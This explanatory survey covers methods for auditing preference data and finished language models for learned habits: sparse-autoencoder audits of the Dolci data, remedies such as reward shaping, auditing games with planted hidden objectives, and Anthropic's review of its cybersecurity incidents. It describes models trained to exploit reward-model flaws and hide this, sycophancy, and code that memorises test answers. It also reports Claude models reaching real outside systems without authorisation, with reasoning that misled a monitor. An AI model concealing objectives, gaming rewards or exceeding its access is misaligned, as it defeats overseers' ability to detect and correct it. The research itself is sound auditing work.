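A preference pair shows which response is better but not why. Suppose the better answer in every pair is accurate and uses bold type, while the other is inaccurate and plain. If a reward model gives u points for accuracy and v points for bold type, the pairs give information only about u + v. If graders choose the accurate, bold answer 88% of the time, the usual formula for preferences gives u + v = 2. Accuracy could be worth 2 points and bold type nothing, or the reverse. Training that starts both at zero and raises them equally ends with 1 point each. The reward model will then predict that people prefer a bold answer to an equally accurate plain one 73% of the time.

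Real datasets contain some pairs that separate the two qualities, but a developer has to know which qualities to look for. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a method that would suggest those qualities.

### Sparse autoencoders

The hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers for each token, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Concepts tend to correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns a long list of such directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state h as a sum of a few of them:

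h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps the sum close to h while forcing nearly all z values to zero.

For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the list of directions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The sum could be 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The autoencoder favours the second option, which uses only one feature. If that feature is active mainly when the text contains an apology, the autoencoder has found a feature for apologies that nobody specified in advance.

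Some autoencoders encourage zeros by penalizing the size of the z values, as *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes. Bhalla and colleagues instead kept only the largest values, an average of 128 per token out of about 65,000 features. Their autoencoder reproduced 83% of the variation in hidden states on the Dolci pairs, so the audit cannot detect anything that appears only in the other 17%. A language model then read examples of text that activated the features and named them. These names are guesses, so people still have to read the examples.

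Many features were too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together. This left 814 groups.

### Two ways to search the pairs

One of the audit's two pipelines starts from features of the responses. It gives each pair a score for each group of features:

u = (features active only in the preferred response − features active only in the rejected one) / features in the group

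Suppose a group has ten features related to refusing. If one is active only in the preferred response and five are active only in the rejected response, u is −0.4, which means the preference in this pair is against refusing.

The pipeline also sorts the pairs into 512 clusters by content, ignoring which response contains it, because sorting by the difference between the responses would by itself produce clusters with large differences. It then compares the average u inside a cluster with the average in all the others. This comparison removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may be longer throughout, which would make many features more active in them.

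The 814 groups and 512 clusters form about 417,000 combinations, and some will look important by chance. The researchers kept only those whose effect had the same sign in both halves of the data. This filter is weak by itself, since a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time, but they also ranked the combinations that passed by the smaller of the two effects.

The other pipeline starts from groups of similar prompts and looks for features that distinguish the preferred responses to those prompts. For example, it can find that the data favours refusals when people ask for harmless advice, even if refusals are no more common among preferred responses overall.

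### What training on Dolci changed

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples and then on its preference pairs. For the pairs, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not require a separate reward model. They then measured how much each group of features changed in the model's own responses.

The response-based pipeline explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt-based pipeline. The prompt-based pipeline's groups often covered only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model much. However, the predictions and the measurements both relied on the same autoencoder, so both would miss any habit that none of its features represented.

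The researchers therefore also tested particular behaviours directly. DPO made the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. It also made the model refuse less often, because in some Dolci pairs the preferred response fulfilled an unsafe request and the rejected one was a refusal. On safety tests, harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. The same pairs also led the model to answer more harmless requests.

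Four narrower habits came from the prompt-based pipeline:

| Behaviour, each tested on 100 prompts | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user on physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Crude fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

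In one of the physics pairs, a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The preferred answer calls this concern "profoundly valid" before explaining, while the rejected one goes straight to a definition. To test for this habit of validating users, the researchers gave the model physics questions containing fake formulas and nonsense equations, which deserve little praise.

The other pairs show how a preference that seems sensible can teach a model something undesirable. Some prompts are requests for a dataset that would suit a research project. One rejected answer is just "coco", the name of an image dataset, while the preferred one explains what the dataset contains. The longer answer is more useful, but training a model to recognise benchmarks may make its test results less reliable. A list of resources with links also looks better than one without, but the links may not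 work.

Bhalla and colleagues say they show some of the most interesting and egregious results, and they don't report how many of the pipeline's other suggestions were wrong. The table is good evidence that the audit can find real problems, but not of how often its suggestions are worth following up.

### Planted traits and four remedies

The researchers first tested ways to prevent unwanted habits on traits they had planted themselves, including excessive formality, overconfidence, and working the word "goblin" into explanations, a habit that had spread through OpenAI's models. To plant a trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show it and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones whose preferred response showed it. They changed the SFT data because DPO alone couldn't teach the traits without damaging the model's other abilities.

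In the goblin version, about half of the model's answers to a set of mostly maths and reasoning questions mentioned goblins. The researchers then repeated DPO with each of four remedies.

**Filtering** removes whole pairs, or only the tokens that express the trait, before training.

**Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward. In DPO, training depends on a margin m, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0. Reward shaping adds λ(s₁ − s₂) to m, where s₁ and s₂ are the trait scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If this adds 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and the model learns less from the pair because the trait already accounts for most of the preference.

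**Steering during training** adds the trait's direction to the model's hidden states. This makes responses with the trait more likely without changing the weights, so training pushes the weights less toward the trait. The researchers remove the added direction after training.

**Inoculation prompting** does much the same with words. The training prompt includes an instruction to show the trait, such as using "goblin" several times as a metaphor. The model can then treat goblins as something the user requested rather than as part of every good answer.

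All four could substantially reduce the planted traits. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which is spread over a whole response, than for habits tied to particular words.

This experiment tested the remedies but not the audit's ability to find an unknown trait. The researchers knew which traits they had planted and built a detector for each from examples. Their goblin detector made no errors on 200 test prompts, which is unsurprising for a trait defined by one word.

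### Restoring refusals

Weaker refusals were a harder test because they came from the original Dolci data. The table gives the share of harmful responses and, in brackets, the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Tulu 3 used its own preference data, and the other three models used Dolci.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
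| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (89%) | 21.7% (99%) | 15.6% (96%) | 4.0% (84%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% (90%) | 13.2% (98%) | 5.8% (93%) | 1.4% (80%) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% (90%) | 14.3% (100%) | 5.1% (98%) | 3.4% (96%) |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% (88%) | 19.7% (98%) | 5.0% (94%) | 0.3% (86%) |

The filter removed the pairs in which the rejected response refused much more clearly than the preferred one. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses more than the filter did, because it can strengthen a behaviour beyond what the data supports, whereas a filter can only remove pairs that discourage it. Both methods kept most of DPO's accuracy gains.

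Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, but three of the four models trained with it answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. A developer who wanted a helpful model might reasonably choose the filter. The table also slightly overstates how well the remedies worked on the two smaller models, because the researchers tried several settings on those models and reported the best.

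Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering worked poorly when the researchers applied it to the preferred responses, and training seemed to make the model less sensitive to the added direction. Steering worked better when they applied it to the rejected responses, which lowered harmful responses in Tulu 3 to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% when they applied it to the preferred ones.

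### Why related features change together

The researchers targeted one kind of formatting at a time and measured the effect on the other four. Most methods reduced several kinds at once. For instance, a detector trained to recognise bold type responded to formatted text in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder were more precise but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder had separate features for bold type in different contexts.

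Even a perfect detector would not solve this. In the ideal formula, the reward for each feature adds its own term to the log-probabilities of the model before training, and that term is easy to delete. But features also occur together in that model's answers, and deleting a reward does not change that.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are plain, 10% have only bold type, 10% have only a table, and 20% have both. Bold type appears in 30% of answers. The developers remove every reward for bold type but keep a reward for tables, which multiplies the weight of answers with tables by four. The weights become 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. Bold type now appears in 47% of answers (0.9/1.9), although no reward targets it directly.

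To bring bold type back to 30%, the developers would have to penalise it, multiplying the weight of every answer that contains it by about 0.48. The penalty would also lower the share of answers with tables from 63% to 55%, because most answers with tables use bold type too. The developers can set each reward separately, but changing one behaviour also affects the other unless the two are independent in the original model.

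### Behaviours made of several features

The remedies did worst on the four narrow habits. They lowered all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was small. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. The model probably learned to add links partly from other pairs, perhaps because those pairs favoured detailed answers that looked well researched.

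A reward that adds one term for physics to another for praise has no term for praise on physics questions specifically. Penalizing all praise would also affect conversations where some encouragement is welcome, but a penalty restricted to physics would rely on few preference pairs. Reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise, though the researchers could not rule out chance.

A habit may also have more than one source. The model still wrote more crude fan fiction after the researchers removed the relevant preference pairs, and they found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. The remaining preference pairs could have strengthened what the model learned from those examples. Likewise, general sycophancy was already high after SFT, and reward shaping during DPO could do little to reduce it without lowering accuracy.

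The researchers had more success when they added a trait with many clear examples. They rewarded a poetic style in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of the dataset. The model then scored higher on a creative-writing benchmark, while its average score on reasoning tests barely changed. Training can therefore make a narrow change when the data separates the desired behaviour from everything else.

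### Two simpler audits

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, audited a finished reward model instead of the data alone. They used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which is meant to make models helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the equation

reward = a constant for the prompt + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + an error

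where each t is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. They call each β a feature imprint, which is the number of points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

They compared versions of a reward model trained with and without this dataset. With the dataset, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the dataset thus seems to have made the model reward harmlessness, as intended, although it still rewarded eloquence. In 26% of the pairs, the model also gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in the human labels, since GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with the same labels.

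This audit is easy to understand and needs only a reward model, some responses and a model to label them. But someone has to choose the features in advance, and hardly anyone would have listed goblins before the incident at OpenAI. Regression also struggles to separate features that nearly always occur together, and Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted too well.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) uses a much smaller sparse autoencoder to avoid choosing features in advance. The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The autoencoder describes this difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of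 being preferred, controlling for length.

The method found that LM Arena voters disliked refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. But HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, so a developer who combined the two datasets would reward opposite behaviours. Reversing the preference in 1,000 of the LM Arena pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere.

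Movva and colleagues' audit is an easy first check because it requires neither the weights of the model to be trained nor a trained reward model. Its 32 features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but they are probably too coarse to find a habit that appears in 0.1% of the data. The regression shows correlations, which a model may learn whether or not they caused people's choices. The researchers also left out most questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. A developer therefore can't use the method to tell whether the preferred answers to maths questions won because they were correct or because they were in bold type.

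## Auditing games: finding a planted objective in a finished model

The Dolci audit started from the training data. Many investigators have only the finished model, or so much data that they need some idea of what to look for. It is hard to test on real products whether investigators can work out from a model what its training rewarded, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and others, who know nothing about the training, try to identify it.

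Human teams have won an auditing game, and AI agents sometimes win similar ones. But the results depend heavily on how the organisers planted the objective, and finding the cause of a real model's behaviour has proved much harder.

### A model that exploits invented flaws

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and health advice lower if it tells people to see a doctor. They trained a Claude Haiku model on synthetic documents describing all these flaws, then used SFT and reinforcement learning to make it exploit most of them. They also trained it to hide what it was doing.

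To check whether the model had learned a single objective rather than dozens of unrelated habits, the researchers left five of the flaws out of the later training. The model had been trained on text about these five but never rewarded for exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Another test used flaws the model had never encountered. The prompt included a news article that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. This is good evidence of a general objective, although a gain of that size also suggests that the model applied it inconsistently.

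Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three identified the objective, using conversations with the model, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

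The game is less informative about forgotten components because its training data contained documents that openly described the flaws. A team that found a few of these documents could read much of the answer. A real reward rarely leaves such a description. OpenAI, for example, could find mentions of goblins in its data, but it had to compare scores to learn which reward favoured them.

### The open replication

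Outsiders could not study the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its data. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they want to study.) They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, pairing responses that exploited many flaws with responses that exploited few.

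DPO made the model exploit the five held-out flaws more often. SFT on the high-scoring responses alone made it exploit them less often than it had after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their data filter caused this drop. The filter was meant to remove every example where one of the five flaws could have applied, but it probably detected a flaw more reliably when the response exploited it than when the response did not. The examples it missed would then have taught the model not to exploit these flaws. DPO would have avoided this problem because it learns from the difference between two responses, and often neither one exploited the held-out flaw.

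After training to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed its objective, even to an automated interrogator that already knew it. Two less direct methods had worked on the original model. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about the flaws. In the other, the model completes a passage that describes the assistant in the third person, and 11.4% did. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples from the first method or 25 from the second to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. Both methods essentially failed on the replica. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, even when both have the same planted objective.

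The model's internal activations were more revealing. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary conversations had a feature that became active when the model exploited quite different flaws, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents describing the flaws. The autoencoder in the original game had been trained on those documents, so this result suggests that auditors may not need a custom-made tool. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and in the ordinary Llama model the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology. They ran no new game and say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team starting from nothing.

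### AuditBench

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

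The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which people had observed it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either SFT on evasive answers or KTO, which also penalised confessions and worked better.

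The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour. It could write up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
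| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's weights. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models trained on documents. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the concealment training used SFT, but slightly lowered it when the training used KTO.

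Average success rates differed widely between kinds of model. Continuing raw text with the helper found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, but in an average of only about 31% on those trained on conversations. This makes sense, because a model that learned about itself from documents is likely to reproduce parts of them when it continues text. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate over all the tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

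Some behaviours were easy to find. Chat alone was enough to identify flattery reliably, since the model flattered people in ordinary answers whether or not it admitted to it. Many forgotten components are probably just as easy to see. Nobody trained OpenAI's models to deny that they liked goblins, for example, so the games may be harder than the real task in this respect. But AuditBench's agent knew there was something to find, which made its task easier. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates also don't show how often the agent would report a behaviour that an ordinary model doesn't have.

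### When the agent has the evidence and misses the answer

Tools that revealed useful evidence when tested on their own often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three ways it arises.

The agent often didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the beginning of a model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model improved results largely by doing this work for the agent.

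Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because it led models to confess to faults they did not have.

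Other agents saw the relevant evidence but misinterpreted it. One planted behaviour was writing code that passes tests by memorising the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

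Better agents should narrow the gap, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available when the benchmark appeared. The last problem may be the hardest to fix, since an agent can test a good hypothesis fairly easily once it has thought of one. In one case, features about AI regulation led the agent to ask about specific laws, and it identified the model's hostility to regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But the researchers had used that model while developing their tools, so the improvement may overstate how much the tool would help on a new model.

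### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The main objection to these games is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant the behaviour by training the model briefly on a single subject, which changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its activations. A tendency that builds up over a whole training pipeline may be spread more widely and harder to distinguish from everything else the model learned.

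Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained small OLMo and Gemma models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Without this control, an auditor might find one version's quirk more easily just because it appears more often.

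The most realistic method repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the preference data changed to favour the quirk. The other methods added training to a finished model. The researchers also made 96 student models by training each to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk from the other family. They used different families to avoid subliminal learning, so the students could learn the quirk only from the visible content of the answers.

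One of the auditing tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It examined activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a second model used the oracle's answers to guess the quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training within OLMo's original DPO stage | 10.8% |
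| Imitating a teacher trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The low figures for student models are a concern because distillation is common. If OpenAI's reused rollouts helped spread the goblins, they did so in a way that seems to leave little for this tool to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the direct methods left a recognisable trace because much of their training data was stylistically unnatural. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, so it doesn't pick up that trace.

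Other choices had less predictable effects. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, although it should have made the quirks harder to find. Changing the source of the submarine examples altered the results even when the quirk, its strength and the training method stayed the same. Shuffling the training data changed little, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences.

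The strongest results also required a comparison with the model from before the quirk was planted. Usually only a developer who has kept the version from before each training stage can make that comparison, and it will reveal only what changed in that stage. The evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. It still shows that a tool's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another with the same planted behaviour.

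Defenders of the games accept much of this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow training may make models easier to audit, but argue that researchers should test each tool on many kinds of planted model, since nobody knows which kind best resembles a future commercial one. Szablewski and colleagues largely agree and recommend adding students of DPO-trained teachers, which are difficult cases that take few resources to make. The paper on the open replication also argues that the replication's planted objective is realistic, because real models do exploit flaws in reward models, and sycophancy is one result.

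This is a good defence of using the games to find out which tools fail. If planted behaviours are generally easier to find, a tool that cannot find them is unlikely to find natural ones. The defence is weaker when success rates are used to estimate what an audit would find in a real product.

### The search for a cause after Claude's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case to compare with the games. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had access to the models, their training data and their transcripts, but found no single root cause.

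In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and clearer evidence hardly changed its behavior until that evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

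Anthropic then looked for the origin of this biased reasoning. It first tested models going back to Claude 4 in 12 simulated scenarios, scoring them from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, and the two newest models less than 2. The bias therefore predated Mythos 5, which scored better than most earlier models.

Anthropic next searched the reinforcement learning episodes. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was only simulated. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The company has since fixed or removed many of the environments.

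Because these rates did not rise during training, Anthropic thinks its environments were not directly rewarding the habit. This evidence is fairly weak, because the trend shows only the net effect of all the training. A few faulty environments could have rewarded the excuse while many others discouraged it. Comparing the scores of responses with and without the excuse on the same task, as OpenAI did for the goblins, would test this more directly.

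In the most informative experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy of it with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. These included tasks the model could not legitimately complete, where it earned the reward only by accepting failure. The saved version scored 5.2 for biased reasoning, the finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the copy scored 2.8.

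Anthropic left such environments out of Mythos 5. It had trained one version with a few early environments, and a second with none but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls removing the environments a mistake. The decision resembles the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o, in which users' approval also outweighed a weak warning.

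As with Claude's blackmail, the evidence for a remedy is stronger than the evidence for a cause. The experiment suggests that more of this training would have reduced the problem, but it doesn't show where the problem came from, because the saved version already had it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the early environments, because the copy was trained on a broader set developed later.

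Biased reasoning also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 stood out. In a simulated version of the cybersecurity test, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39%. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between models in a related test. In a third simulation, the company included a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards. That version carried out an attack in 38% of runs, and none of the ordinary models did. This shows that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

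A behaviour produced by a real training pipeline may have no single cause, whereas the organisers of an auditing game choose one objective and know when someone has named it. A general habit of excusing shortcuts, some faulty tasks and too little training on when to stop could each contribute to the behaviour, and removing any one of them might change it only slightly.

### What a clean audit is worth

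Anthropic also says its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no solution within its permitted scope. AuditBench had shown a similar weakness in Petri, a public tool related to Anthropic's own auditing program. Petri's default scenarios covered a fairly narrow range of situations, and it often missed behaviours outside that range.

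A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious hidden fault before the audit, and d the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the fault is there after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + 1 − p )

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 87%, about the best rate for any group of models in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.4%. If d is 22%, the average for the hardest group, a clean result lowers it only to 8%. Repeating the audit helps less than d suggests, because an agent that never asks the right question will miss the same fault every time.

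Outside reviewers have raised this problem with Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how Anthropic actually trained the models, and its alignment assessment. The evidence from adversarial training faces the same objection as the auditing games, since faults that researchers produce on purpose may differ from those that arise by accident.

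Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

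Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions but could not look for hidden faults themselves. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Investigators with that access can ask why the company added or removed a training environment, which they could not learn by testing the finished model.

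## Olmo 3: tracing behaviour through a published pipeline

Outsiders usually need a developer's permission to see how a model was trained, but Ai2 published Olmo 3's whole pipeline in November 2025. Anyone can download the data for a stage, go back to the model as it was before that stage, and repeat the training with one change. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" in its announcement of *Olmo 3*.

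The published record has helped researchers find the stage at which some habits appeared. Researchers also traced an unsafe habit in an earlier Olmo model to particular preference pairs. But for many ordinary habits, removing the examples that seemed responsible made no difference.

### What the record contains

*Olmo 3* describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each training stage, Ai2 released the exact training mix, the larger pool from which the team selected it, the code, and checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights). The pools contain 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for mid-training and 640 billion for a stage on long documents. The Dolci post-training data includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, preference pairs and prompts for reinforcement learning.

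The record is less complete where other models wrote the data. About 58% of the 100 billion tokens in mid-training came from sources that the paper labels synthetic. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of the reasoning examples, and Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts used for SFT of the reasoning models. Ai2 names these models, but it has no full record of how their developers trained them. If R1's answers carried over a behaviour from a forgotten reward term, an investigator could trace it to R1 but no further.

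Some of these answers called the assistant by another model's name, and Ai2 removed them before training the 32-billion-parameter version. A filter that finds names may still miss traits that pass through data without visible signs.

The final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took only nine of those days, so starting from a checkpoint saves most of the expense. Leon Bergen, who worked on the Dolci audit, said his team could change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official checkpoints, instead of guessing which part caused an effect (quoted in Ai2, 2026).

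### Comparing checkpoints

An investigator can find the stage where a behaviour appeared by running the same test on the checkpoints before and after each stage. *Where do LLM values come from* applied this method to five versions of Olmo 3 7B, using 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO, which agrees with the Dolci audit. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only results that a program could verify.

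This required about 220,000 answers but no training. It is strong evidence about the stage, but not about which of its many examples mattered.

The test can mislead because, for some values, the example answers that showed the strongest support were mostly refusals. A model that only refuses less often will then seem to have changed many of its values at once.

A habit can also seem to appear during SFT just because the earlier model couldn't hold a conversation. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that Olmo 3 7B gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time after mid-training. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", it matched the fine-tuned model on some habits, but the two still differed on bold type, refusals and telling users that their feelings were valid.

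### Matching answers to training text

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that also occur in its training data and shows the matching documents. For OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Ai2 has already built the index and offers the tool in its online playground, so a search takes the user almost no effort.

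A match shows only where the model could have learned some words. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would have about 4,600 matches in this index. Only about one document in 1,900 comes from post-training, so the results may be mostly web pages even when a post-training example caused the behaviour.

A model's good score on a test may not come from leaked test problems, even when its training data contains all of them. Ai2 found all of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, in the mid-training data it was preparing for Olmo 3. The team trained one model on this data and another on a version without the leaked benchmarks. The second model did better on GSM8K, probably because the leaked problems had a different format from the test.

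### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example were missing. Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its loss on example z, which is larger when the model predicts the example badly. Suppose training has minimised the average loss R(θ) over n examples. If z then receives a small extra weight ε, the weights move by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where

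∇R(θ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

Here ∇ means the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum, so for a small move it is approximately HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is the table of second derivatives of R. This gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. If f(θ) is the log-probability of the behaviour under investigation, then

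change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Suppose a model has one weight and 100 examples, H is 2, the slope of f is 3, and the slope of the loss on z is −4. The estimated change is 3 × (−4) / (2 × 100), or −0.06, so the behaviour would be about 6% less likely without z.

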